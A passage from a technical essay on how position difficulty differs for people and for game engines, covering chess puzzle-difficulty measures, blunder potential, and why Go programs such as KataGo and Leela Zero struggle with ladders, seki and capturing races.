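Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, found that how often an engine's preferred move changes with search depth depends on the quality of its evaluation function and on how good the position is for the side to move. A complexity estimate based on these changes can therefore be high with one engine and low with another, even though the position is the same for a human player.

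### Tactical problems and meaningful trees

The measure works poorly on tactical problems, in which the solver has to calculate a winning sequence. Engines solve most of these at very low depths, so the preferred move rarely changes and easy and hard problems get similar scores. In *Algorithm to determine the difficulty of a chess problem*, a post on a programmers' forum, Porti reports that a simpler version, the depth at which the engine first finds the solution, was unreliable. *Computationally Estimating the Solvability of Forced Mate Sequences* (Iqbal, 2019) combines the engine's solving time with the number of pieces, their total value, the length of the mate and the number of variations.

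Asking strong players to judge difficulty is not a reliable substitute. *Computer-based estimation of the difficulty of chess tactical problems* (Stoiljkovikj, 2015) summarises an experiment by Hristova, Guid and Bratko on whether chess players can sort tactical problems by difficulty. Even experts did this badly, and a player's rating was a poor predictor of success. This may be because someone who spots the key idea at once learns little about why other people miss it.

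Stoiljkovikj's own approach, which he developed with Guid and Bratko, was to cut the engine's search tree down to the moves that a person would seriously consider. He called the result a meaningful tree and built it as follows:

1. When it is the solver's turn, keep the moves that leave the solver at least two pawns ahead, according to a Stockfish search of ten half-moves.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, keep the best reply and any other reply within half a pawn of it.
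3. Continue for up to five half-moves.

One of his examples is rated 2016 on the training site Chess Tempo, although few pieces are on the board. A white pawn attacks Black's rook on e5. The rook must move but stay on the e-file to keep attacking a white bishop. Only the retreat to e8 wins, because there the rook also protects Black's other rook, but every square on the file looks equally good. White has one sensible reply, after which Black again has only one winning move. White then has five sensible replies, and each leaves Black with only one winning move.

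In an easy example, rated 997, Black captures a bishop with check and attacks White's queen at the same time. By Black's third move, the advantage is so large that many moves win. Stoiljkovikj found that the tree widened at the bottom in this way in many of the easy problems.

He then tested whether a program could sort problems by the shape of their trees. He took 900 problems from Chess Tempo, 300 each of easy, medium and hard, and computed 17 features for each problem. Ten mainly describe the tree, including its size, how much it branches, and how often a player has only one good answer. One of these ten counts tempting first moves that fail to a single reply. The other seven concern chess more directly, such as how far the pieces move and how much material each side has.

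The best classifiers put 81% of the problems in the right group using all 17 features, and 80% using only the ten tree features. With only the seven chess features, accuracy was between 41% and 49%. Guessing would give 33%.

These figures are good evidence that the shape of the tree is informative about human difficulty. But the task was easier than ranking an ordinary collection of puzzles. The average ratings of the three groups were about 415 points apart, while ratings within each group had a standard deviation of less than 100, so there were few borderline cases. None of the seven chess features describes a pattern such as a fork or a pin, so their low score does not show that chess knowledge matters little.

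Independent research gives some support for looking at calculation. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot proposed that players first recognise a familiar motif and then calculate to check whether it works. *Pattern or Calculation?*, a study of non-expert players, cites work by Bratko, Hristova and Guid in which calculation distinguished successful solvers from unsuccessful ones better than recognition did.

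### Moves that look better at greater depth

Biswas and Regan (2015), in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, turned from puzzles to tournament games. They had Stockfish evaluate every reasonable move at each depth from 1 to 19. Let δ(d) be the amount by which a move falls short of the best move at depth d, scaled so that differences count for less when one side is far ahead. The move's swing is

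sw = Σ (δ(d) − δ(19)), summed over all depths d.

If an engine searches to only four depths and rates a move 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and finally 0 pawns behind the best, the move's swing is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7. This positive swing indicates a good move that looks bad at first. A move that starts level with the best and ends 1.5 pawns behind has a negative swing and is a trap for anyone who stops calculating early.

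Biswas and Regan also defined a difficulty score for the whole position, which multiplies two quantities. The first is how much the ranking of the moves changes from each depth to the next, measured by a version of Kendall's tau that gives little weight to bad moves. The second is the depth by which half of the total change in the moves' values has occurred. A position is therefore difficult if the ranking keeps changing and much of the change in values comes late.

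They applied both scores to tournament games between players rated close to 2200, 2300 and so on up to 2700, and to the 900 games of the 2013 World Blitz Championship, in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. The table shows the share of positions in which the player chose Stockfish's best move, calculated from their counts.

| Players | Best move has swing below 1 | Best move has swing of 4 to 5 | Difficulty below 1 | Difficulty of 4 to 5 |
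|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2200 | 62% | 21% | 85% | 32% |
| Rated 2700 | 72% | 29% | 91% | 40% |
| World Blitz | 60% | 18% | 80% | 31% |

Whether players found Stockfish's move depended far more on the position than on their rating. Masters rated 2200 found it in 85% of the easiest positions, while players rated 2700, among the best in the world, found it in only 40% of the hardest.

Part of that effect may not be human error. If several moves are almost equally good, their order will keep changing as the search deepens, which raises the difficulty score. A player who chooses a different one of these moves from the engine has lost nothing, but is counted as having missed the engine's move. Biswas and Regan also estimate that Stockfish at depth 19 plays at a strength of about 2650, so the strongest players in the sample may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with it.

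Comparing tied moves avoids these problems. Earlier work had found that when two moves have exactly the same value at depth 19, players choose the one listed first 58% of the time. Biswas and Regan found that in 28,782 ties, the first-listed move had an average swing of 1.27, against 1.99 for the second. People apparently prefer the move that already looked good at low depth. The quality of the moves cannot explain this preference, so it is the best evidence in their paper that shallow engine searches resemble human judgment. Their *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data*, also from 2015, relates search depth to satisficing, the habit of accepting an option that seems good enough without looking further.

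### Blunder potential

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases to look up the true result of positions with at most six pieces, so they could count errors without relying on an engine's evaluation. They took 24.6 million such positions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments. As in the tablebase study of Stockfish and Leela, they left out lost positions and counted move errors, which they call blunders.

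They measured the danger of a position P by its blunder potential,

β(P) = b(P)/n(P),

where n(P) is the number of legal moves and b(P) is the number of those that are blunders. It is the chance that a player choosing at random would go wrong. Real players do better than chance, and a simple model describes how much better. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

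β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. In a position where half the moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. Where nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%.

Differences in blunder potential affected blunder rates more than very large differences in skill did. Amateurs at every rating from 1200 to 1800 blundered less often at a given blunder potential than 1800-rated players did when it was 0.2 higher, although an 1800-rated player almost always beats a 1200-rated one. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

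Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder. They used 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All features of the position | 75% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Everything together | 75% |

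The number of blunders open to the opponent on the next move, one of the features of the position, added only two points. Ratings and time added nothing once the program had the position. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions and were asked which one White had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. Their difficulty in judging what other players will get wrong agrees with the experiment by Hristova, Guid and Bratko.

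Skill still matters, because a small difference in error rate per move adds up over a game. A player who errs on 2% of moves has about a 55% chance of making at least one error in forty moves, while a player who errs on 4% has about an 80% chance. Skill also appears to matter less when very different positions are compared with one another. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, for 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

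### Positions in which stronger players err more

Some six-piece positions occurred thousands of times in the amateur games, so Anderson and colleagues could plot the blunder rate against rating for a single position. Among the most frequent positions, they found several in which the rate stayed about the same as rating rose, rather than falling as one would usually expect. They also found several in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and called these positions skill-anomalous.

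In each skill-anomalous example, the player to move had a forced win and could not do worse than draw, so the stronger players who gave the win away were not taking a calculated risk. Haste does not explain the pattern either. In a longer journal version of the study, Anderson et al. (2017) kept only the cases in which the player had at least ten seconds left and spent longer than the median time of 0.735 seconds on the move. The data became noisier, but every position stayed in the same category. Still, these were three-minute games, and a player who spends a second on a move is relying mostly on habit.

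Anderson et al. compare the pattern to a stage in learning English. Children first say "spoke", switch to "speaked" when they learn the past-tense rule, and return to "spoke" once they know the exceptions. Similarly, an improving chess player may learn a principle that is usually right and apply it in a position where it fails, while a weaker player who never learned it is not misled. The study did not test this explanation, and it had too few games by very strong players to show whether they stop making these errors.

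These positions show that no single ranking by difficulty holds for all players. If one position gets easier as players' ratings rise and another gets harder, their order of difficulty may be reversed between weak and strong players, as it can be between people and an engine.

### Quiet moves, retreats and general rules

All these measures depend on what moves lead to, and none accounts for how easily a person notices a move. Stoiljkovikj's two example problems each have exactly one winning first move. In the problem rated 997, it is a capture with check, which most players examine at once. In the problem rated 2016, it is a quiet rook retreat. His program could distinguish the two by the later branches of the tree, but if those branches had looked alike, it would have had little else to distinguish them by. One of his features records how far a piece moves, but none records whether it moves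 forwards or backwards, or whether the move gives check.

Blunder potential also doesn't measure how hard a sound move is to find. Anderson and colleagues point out that the only sound move is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. A position with one sound move out of thirty has a blunder potential of 0.97, whether that move is an automatic recapture or a retreat that few players would consider.

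Engine-based measures can also overrate a position's difficulty when people know a general rule that solves it. Suppose White has a king on a1 and a pawn on h4, Black has only a king on c4, and it is White's turn. Players learn early to imagine a square with one side running from the pawn to the end of its file. If the black king cannot step into the square, it cannot catch the pawn. Here the square reaches only to the d-file, so a player who knows the rule can see without calculating that White wins by pushing the pawn at once. An engine that counts only material would have to search seven half-moves to find the new queen. At shallower depths the push would score no better than a king move, so its swing is large. White's three king moves all let the black king into the square and lose the win, so the blunder potential is 0.75. Both measures therefore class this simple position as dangerous.

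Capablanca's games may contain many decisions of this kind. Guid and Bratko cite Garry Kasparov's view that Capablanca sometimes did not bother to calculate deep variations because general principles justified his moves so well. Such a position gets a low complexity score only if the engine's evaluation happens to favour his move from the start.

In fortresses, the estimated difficulty also depends on who decides which moves are errors. In Penrose's pawn-wall position of 1994, White has seven legal moves: six king moves and the capture of a rook. Only the capture loses, so the true blunder potential is 1/7, or 0.14, and the amateur curve gives a blunder rate of about 1%. This is a rough guide, since the curve comes from positions with six pieces or fewer, but it agrees with Penrose's remark that a beginner would draw. An engine that counts material would wrongly label the capture as the only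 correct move, raising the blunder potential to 6/7 and the predicted blunder rate to about 29%. Guid and Bratko's study of the champions would have excluded this position because it ignored moves when both the best move and the move played scored more than two pawns from equality.

Human difficulty also depends on things that are not on the board. Anderson et al. compared games that reached the same position after different moves by the opponent. For more than 10% of frequent positions, the blunder rate differed by at least 5 percentage points between the two most common preceding moves, and for more than 1% it differed by at least 20. The opponent's last move may draw the player's attention to the wrong part of the board, or the earlier moves may show that the player has misunderstood the position. A measure computed from the position alone gives the same number whichever move came before.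 Later predictors, such as the one in Björkqvist's *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles by Combining Fine-Tuned Maia-2*, add a network trained on human games to the engine's features.

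## Ladders, seki and capturing races in neural Go programs, from 2016

Go players, like chess players, learn short rules that replace long calculations. One of the first rules they learn is for the ladder, a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Neural Go programs were slow to learn ladders, and KataGo still uses hand-written code to help with them. Seki and capturing races cause related trouble, because a single empty point can decide whether a large group lives.

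### How a beginner reads a ladder

In the diagrams below, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point. A group with one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

```
7  . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . * .
5  . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . .
3  . X O . . . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g
```

White's stone on c3 has two liberties, c4 and d3. Black plays c4, which leaves only d3, so White extends there. The enlarged group again has two liberties, d4 and e3. Black plays e3, White extends to d4, Black plays d5, and the same shape has now moved one step up and to the right. After fourteen moves the board looks like this:

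```
7  . . . . . X .
6  . . . . X O O
5  . . . X O O X
4  . . X O O X .
3  . X O O X . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g
```

White has run into the edge. The group's last liberty is g7, and Black plays there and captures eight stones.

Now suppose White had a stone on f6, the point with the asterisk, from the start. When the ladder reaches e5, White's next extension connects to that stone and gains several liberties at once. White escapes, and Black has scattered stones that White can attack.

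Once a beginner sees that the shape repeats, they can follow the diagonal across the board to see what it meets, without calculating all fifteen moves. The stones die if the diagonal meets the edge and escape if it meets a friendly stone. The rule takes no longer to apply on a full 19-by-19 board, where the same ladder would last 63 moves because each diagonal step takes four.

### Why a network finds ladders hard

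The networks in these programs consist mainly of convolutional layers. In a typical layer, the new value at each point depends only on that point and its eight neighbours, so information travels one point per layer. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go entirely from self-play, had a network with 20 blocks of two such layers each. Information could therefore travel about 40 points, more than enough to cross the board, but the network still had to learn to pass it along the right diagonal without losing it.

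Self-play at first does little to help a network learn to read ladders. A network can learn about eyes from small groups and then move on to larger ones, but if it follows a ladder correctly for only half its length, it gets the wrong answer. If neither copy of the program can read ladders, the winner of a game with a decisive ladder is close to random, so the network learns little from the result. Once both copies can read them, they avoid starting ladders that fail, and long ladders rarely appear on the board.

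In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero quickly learned life and death, capturing races and standard corner openings, but learned ladders only much later in training, which surprised them. They reported this as an observation and gave no test or date for it.

### Long forced lines and tree search

A tree search can play a ladder out instead of judging it from the current position alone, but the longer the ladder, the less likely the search is to follow it to the end. Suppose the policy network gives the correct next move a probability of 0.9 at every step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole line a probability of about 4% for 30 moves and about 0.13% for the 63-move ladder.

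Wu notes that when all moves look equally good, KataGo's search formula spreads visits roughly in proportion to the policy probabilities. By these figures, about 68 of 1,600 visits to the start of the line would then get 30 moves deep, and about two would reach the end of the long ladder.

A real search does better than this because the extension soon looks better than the other moves. If the defender fails to extend, the attacker captures the stones on the next move, and even a weak network rates the resulting position as bad for the defender. The search then gives more visits to the extension. If this raises the share of visits that follow the correct move from 90% to 99% at each move, about 74% of the visits get 30 moves deep.

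The early visits still count toward the average. Suppose a ladder fails for the attacker. The first 1,000 visits stop partway along it and return a winning chance of 0.7, and the next 600 reach the end and return 0.1. The average is 0.475, so the search would still choose the ladder over a safe move worth 0.45. With more visits, the average would keep falling and the search would eventually switch to the safe move.

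Each move the program plays brings the end of the ladder closer, so it will eventually detect that the ladder fails, but by then the mistake may have badly damaged its position. Wang and colleagues point out that the defender's escape usually leaves the attacker disastrously overextended.

Wang and colleagues also built a position without a ladder in which a long sequence is easy for people and hard for KataGo. Black has several disconnected columns of stones and wins by joining them up around a large white group. Whenever White plays between two of the columns, Black connects those two. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any remaining pair. This rule always wins, yet KataGo lost 40% of the games when it played Black against a copy of itself.

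Wang and colleagues suggest that the position is difficult because the program must follow the rule without making a single mistake. A program that answered each threat correctly 95% of the time would lose about 40% of games with ten threats. The position would not come up in a normal game, and they did not test people on it, but Black's strategy, as they describe it, leaves a person little to work out.

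### ELF OpenGo's test on 100 ladders

Facebook's ELF OpenGo was an open copy of AlphaZero. An early version beat four of the world's top 30 professionals 20 games to nil. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program's evaluation sometimes dropped suddenly during these games, which revealed weaknesses such as poor handling of ladders. The professionals gained an advantage from these mistakes but could not keep it.

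To measure the weakness, Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from a server where Go programs play one another. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections, which made 800 positions. They recorded how often successive versions of the network, with search, made the wrong move.

The mistake rate fell during training, but not steadily. It rose each time the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, was reduced, and then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits (called "rollouts" in the paper) generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them, even late in training.

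The arithmetic above may explain why four times the search brought only a limited improvement. If 90% of visits follow the correct move at each step, about 68 of 1,600 visits reach a depth of 30 moves. With 6,400 visits, the same number reach a depth of about 43, which is still shorter than a ladder across the whole board.

Tian and colleagues concluded that the network never fully mastered ladders, although human beginners understand them after a few examples. They suspected that convolutional networks have no natural way to represent a ladder and memorise particular cases instead. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding layers that directly link distant points raised ladder accuracy from 59% to 80%, which is consistent with this explanation.

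The evidence for a reversal is good but incomplete. The decisive positions came from a server where ELF OpenGo had been playing, so they may have been harder than ordinary ladders. No one gave the same 100 positions to beginners, and a beginner who knows the rule can still misread a ladder that passes close to several stones without running into any of them.

### What happens inside Leela Zero

Leela Zero, a public project that copied AlphaGo Zero's design almost exactly, gives its network only the recent board positions and whose turn it is, with no special information about ladders. The network can still judge simple ladders without any search. On 50 pairs of boards that differed by one distant stone, it typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 40% when the ladder worked and 3% when the stone broke it.

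Researchers have used activation patching to trace how the network does this. They run the network on the board where the ladder works, but replace some of its internal numbers with those from the board where the ladder fails. If the output changes to match the second board, those numbers carry the relevant information.

The strongest Leela Zero network has 40 blocks, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Replacing the same channel in each of the first five blocks, a total of 1,805 numbers (five for each of the board's 361 points), produced about 80% of the full effect on the logarithm of the move's probability. This is enough to lower a typical probability of 40% to roughly 6%. Replacing the next most important channel produced about 16% of the full effect.

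The channel responds to the distant stone almost as early as possible. Information travels at most two points per block, so on one test board it needed at least four blocks to reach the start of the ladder from that stone. By then the channel differed sharply between the two boards.

This is more systematic than memorising individual positions, but it is not the beginner's rule. The channel stays almost the same if a black stone moves so that there is no longer a ladder, so other parts of the network must recognise the ladder itself. The network also has to learn each diagonal direction separately, and similar channels seem to handle the other directions. The network's judgment got much worse when the ladder on the board was longer or shorter than the two lengths used in the main test, whereas the starting length makes no difference to a person.

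So Tian and colleagues were probably half right. A convolutional network can learn a general way to check for a stone in the ladder's path, but what Leela Zero learned works best on ladders of familiar lengths. The study covered only simple ladders with a single stone in the way and did not test how often the complete program with search makes mistakes.

### KataGo's ladder input

Wu avoided most of the problem by having ordinary code read the ladders. At each step of a ladder the defender has one sensible move and the attacker at most two, so a small program can play it out exactly and quickly. The original AlphaGo of 2016 also received ladder information from outside its network.

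KataGo's network receives the results as extra inputs, each a map of the board. Three mark the stones that a ladder could capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago. A fourth marks the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. Wu, posting as lightvector in *A new run of KataGo released*, explained that the earlier turns help the network detect when a move has broken a ladder or made one work. KataGo should therefore never be wrong about whether a direct ladder works, although it still has to learn how to use that information. A forum user in the same thread estimated that a program without such help might need 3,000 to 4,000 visits to evaluate a ladder reliably.

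Other inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties and areas that are certainly alive. Wu trained a version of KataGo without any of the Go-specific inputs and without two small shortcuts for ending games. After about two days of training, it was 161 Elo points weaker than the full version, and it needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu removed all of these features at once, so the experiment does not show how much the ladder inputs contributed.

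The ladder code works because Go players already knew about the problem and an exact solution is easy to program. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can write such code for an unknown flaw, and that doing so would be too difficult for some known flaws.

### Why neither side attacks in a seki

A surrounded group normally needs two eyes to live, but in a seki, groups without eyes can live. This diagram shows a corner of a larger board. The outer stones of both colours belong to groups that are safely alive.

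```
4  O O X X X
3  O X O O X
2  O X . O X
1  O X . O X
   a b c d e
```

Black's three stones on the b-file are surrounded, and so are White's four stones on c3 and the d-file. Neither group has an eye, and both have the same two liberties, c1 and c2.

If Black plays c2 to attack, Black's own group has only one liberty left, at c1, and White captures it by playing there. If White plays c2, Black plays c1 and captures White's group. Whoever attacks first loses their group, but Go allows players to pass, so neither has to attack and both groups stay on the board until the end of the game.

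Without the black stone on e2, White's group has a third liberty, which Black's group does not share. If White moves first, White can safely play c1. This puts Black's group in atari at c2, while White's group still has liberties at c2 and e2. Black can fill only one of them before White captures, and cannot fill c2, because that would capture nothing and leave Black's group with no liberties. If Black moves first, Black fills e2 and restores the seki.

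Surrounded groups without eyes are usually dead, so a network trained on millions of ordinary groups is likely to judge them that way. To judge a seki correctly, it has to make an exception when the liberties add up in a particular way, but not when there is one liberty too many.

There is little direct evidence of how often programs fail at this. Wang and colleagues' appendix of known failures in Go programs, which draws largely on discussions with Wu, does not include seki. Search should also handle simple examples like the one above easily, since playing out either attack takes only two moves. The better-documented failures involve larger groups, where a similar count takes many more moves to resolve.

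### Counting a capturing race

In a capturing race, two surrounded groups each try to capture the other first. Here the outer stones are again alive.

```
4  O O O X X X
3  O . X O . X
2  O . X O . X
1  O . X O . X
   a b c d e f
```

Black's group on the c-file has three liberties on the b-file, and White's group on the d-file has three on the e-file. The players take turns filling each other's liberties, so whoever moves first is first to fill all three and captures the other group. If White had a fourth liberty, White would win even if Black moved first.

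When the groups share liberties, the player who wants to capture has to fill those as well, and this also uses up the player's own liberties. Suppose neither group has an eye. Let a be the number of unshared liberties of the group whose owner moves first, b the number of the other group's, and s the number that they share. The first player can capture the other group if

a ≥ b + s − 1, when s is at least 1.

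With no shared liberties, the condition is a ≥ b. In the seki above, a and b are both 0 and s is 2, so the condition fails for both players and neither can capture. After the stone on e2 disappears, White has a = 1 and can capture if it is White's turn.

Real races have many exceptions to this formula. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists several that a network has to learn. A group with a large eye usually beats one with a small eye, and eyes of different sizes are worth different numbers of liberties. Sometimes a player has to make a preparatory move before it is safe to fill a liberty, so that liberty takes two moves to remove. The groups may also fight over a ko, a position in which the players could recapture single stones forever if the rules did not forbid immediate repetition. Some races involve three or four groups.

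Wu, a strong player who has trained these networks for years, says a person can often count such a race after learning a few principles, while a network seems to need examples of most combinations. This is his opinion rather than an experimental result.

Search has more trouble with a plain race than with a ladder of the same length, because the players can fill the liberties in any order without changing the result. The three-against-three race has 36 possible orders, and a race with eight liberties each has more than 1.6 billion. A person counts eight against eight and sees that whoever moves first wins. A plain search tree treats each order as a separate line, and if it divides 1,600 visits equally among them, it gets only three or four moves deep. The network steers the search toward some orders, so it looks further ahead, but it still has to follow one of them for 15 moves to confirm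 the result.

Wang and colleagues also report a simpler failure, in which programs have occasionally missed that they or their opponent could capture stones on the next move. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual positions, which an intermediate player would easily have judged correctly.

KataGo's liberty inputs reduce this problem, but they mark only stones with one, two or three liberties. In a race between groups with seven and eight liberties, the network has to compute the difference itself until the race is nearly over.

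### KataGo against perfect play

Go has no equivalent of the chess tablebases, but some endgames split into small, separate areas that a program can solve exactly. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used such a program to check KataGo's moves. They began with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. They also used versions of the problems with clearer boundaries between the areas, positions reached by playing on perfectly, and simplified versions of one problem.

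The table shows how often a strong KataGo network chose a correct move.

| Positions | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58% | 74% |
| 22 modified versions | 62% | 77% |
| 126 from perfectly played continuations | 94% | 98% |
| 371 simplified versions of one problem | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are much easier, partly because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves. Husna and Müller also had KataGo play complete endgames at 500 visits a move against the exact solver. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the third set, which is about the chance that a player who is right 98.3% of the time makes six correct moves in a row.

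More search did not reliably help. As the strong network's search grew from 100 to 102,400 visits, its success rate rose and then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched further. In another, only one move wins, but after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to a losing move that the network had originally given a low probability.

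In the first of these problems, KataGo's estimates for the winning and losing moves were about equally high. If the network cannot distinguish a win by half a point from a loss by half a point, extra visits may only change which move happens to be rated slightly higher. The same could happen in a capturing race if the network could not distinguish seven liberties from eight. But a race has a clear end, and a search that reaches it will find the answer.

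Husna and Müller did not test people, so these mistakes are not evidence of a reversal. They describe as simple some endgames that KataGo got wrong, particularly those with long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a capture worth slightly less than the best move. But a human player could easily misjudge such a small difference too.

### Life-and-death problems

In a life-and-death problem, the task is to determine whether a particular group can survive. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, examined a program that combines a neural network with tree search and continues until it has proved that the group lives whatever the opponent does. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known collection by the professional Cho Chikun, each within five minutes.

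Its network was badly wrong about some rare patterns. One problem involves *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones", a tactic in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays where those stones were to capture some of the opponent's. On a scale from −1 to 1, the network gave White 0.99 in a position that Black was winning. In a similar problem, it gave Black 0.99 after White's correct first move. Search eventually changed that to −0.95.

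Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training data. Search could correct the network here because each line ends in a position where the program can prove that the group is alive or detect that it is dead. With enough visits, these exact results outweigh the wrong estimates.

Their figures may also include a reversal. The older version of their solver reuses a result only if the whole board matches a position it has already searched. The newer version also reuses results when just the relevant part of the board matches. The table gives the number of positions each version searched to solve two of the problems.

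| Problem | Difficulty for experienced players | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black makes two eyes in a small space | Not considered difficult | 184,990 | 90,649 |
| Black lives by *ishinoshita*, twice | Difficult | 522,342 | 46,557 |

The older version of the program needed more work on the problem that people find harder. A change in how the program stores results reversed the order, so the newer version needed more work on the easier problem. The difficulty for people is based on descriptions by Shih and colleagues rather than measured success rates, and one pair of problems shows only that such a reversal can happen.

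The solver also found things that people had overlooked. Cho's book gives only one correct first move for one problem, but the solver proved that another move also works. In a second problem, the solver found a move that keeps the group alive but that Cho rejects because it leaves the group with less territory.

### The flying dagger opening

Some of the best-known weaknesses of Go programs occur in positions that people also find very hard. One example is the flying dagger, a family of extremely complicated corner openings named after the professional Mi Yuting. In some variations, a player must find an unusual move or fall behind. Wang and colleagues report that Wu fixed KataGo's play by adding many of these variations to its training, while other programs still got some wrong.

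A very low policy probability can cause mistakes like these. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) discusses earlier work that found such blind spots in famous problems with one brilliant move. The network gave the best move a probability of almost zero, but the move the program chose instead looked reasonable to amateurs, even when they knew the right answer. Lan and colleagues therefore class these positions as hard for both people and programs, and distinguish them from positions in which an ordinary player would do better than the program. They found positions of the second kind for at least 58% of the games they selected.

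### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

*Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese problem collection from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The position fills the whole board, and the solver has to find the best result for both sides. People have spent years on it and published books about it without settling the answer.

The position centres on a *hanezeki*, a rare formation in which a string of more than a dozen stones is in atari, but the opponent has to wait to capture it because capturing at the wrong moment loses a larger capturing race. A program that has learned from ordinary games will treat such a string as effectively captured, and Wu found that all existing programs, including KataGo, could hardly handle the position.

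In 2019 Wu trained KataGo specially for this problem and described the results in *Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked. He started with a network that was already superhuman at ordinary Go and trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem's first position or from a position in its known variations, and the rest were ordinary games. Wu gave KataGo no information about which moves human analysts preferred. He adjusted the points that White receives so that KataGo rated each starting position about even, so a single point could decide the game.

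By the end of the week, KataGo had found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. Its evaluations changed correctly when a major fight depended on a single liberty. It also suggested three new moves. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but with these moves KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two. It still made large errors in some variations, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

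Since the training process was otherwise much the same, the week's results suggest the main obstacle was a lack of suitable examples. A convolutional network could learn to judge an unusual race to within one liberty if it saw enough games from that position. But this took a week of training on a single problem, and the network may have learned little about other races. Wu said in the Go Magic interview that networks trained on many examples of a rare pattern still fail on some combinations.

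Volunteers continued the training for months after Wu's first run and studied the new variations by hand. By February 2022, after about eleven months of total training, they had a main line of 205 moves that ended with White ahead by one point. Wu thought people and KataGo working together had, at least for a while, understood the problem a little better than either did alone.

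## Different mistakes in Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, from 2017

The strongest chess engines now follow two designs. Stockfish uses a small, fast network to search a huge tree, while Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, uses a large, slow network to search a far smaller one. One engine can solve in seconds a position that the other fails to solve, so the ranking of positions from easy to hard differs between engines, as it does between people.

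### Speed and judgment

Stockfish's network has four layers. The version of Leela's network that several researchers have studied has 15 layers and about 109 million adjustable numbers, and it needs a graphics processor to run at a useful speed. According to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022), Stockfish searched an average of 150 million positions a second in the final of a 2021 tournament, about 1,100 times Leela's average of 140,000.

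Leela compensates by judging each position better. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's network reaches a Lichess rating above 2600 without any search. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Stockfish had to search about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela's strength at the paper's settings.

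These differences suggest where each engine is likely to go wrong. Stockfish should do well when a long forced line decides the game. Its shortcuts may delay finding that line, because they reduce the search depth for moves that lose material, but each shortcut stops applying beyond a certain depth. With enough time, the engine reaches the end of the line, and a forced mate there overrides every earlier evaluation. Stockfish should do badly when the result depends on a lasting feature that its small network misjudges, such as a wall of pawns, because deeper search then returns the same score.

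Leela's large network has more room to learn such features. Leela should be weaker on long lines that look bad until the end. Suppose the policy network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10% and nearly all the rest to one other move, and the search so far rates the sacrifice 0.05 lower than that move. Leela's search rule has the same form as KataGo's, and with KataGo's constant the sacrifice gets only about 2,200 of the first million visits. Increasing the search a hundredfold, to 100 million visits, gives the sacrifice only ten times as many, about 22,000.

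Both engines should misjudge positions unlike any in their training games, since neither network has had a reason to learn them.

### Plaskett's puzzle

A well-known endgame study by Gijs van Breukelen is a good test of long forced lines. White is behind in material but can force checkmate. In the intended solution, White gives up a knight, promotes a pawn to a queen, lets Black capture the queen too, and then mates with a bishop. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed the study to players at a Brussels tournament in 1987. Several of the world's best players could not solve it, but the former world champion Mikhail Tal eventually did, during a break in a park.

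Maharaj and colleagues gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and to Leela with network 609950, both at default settings. They used a corrected version because Black can escape the mate in the original, although White still wins.

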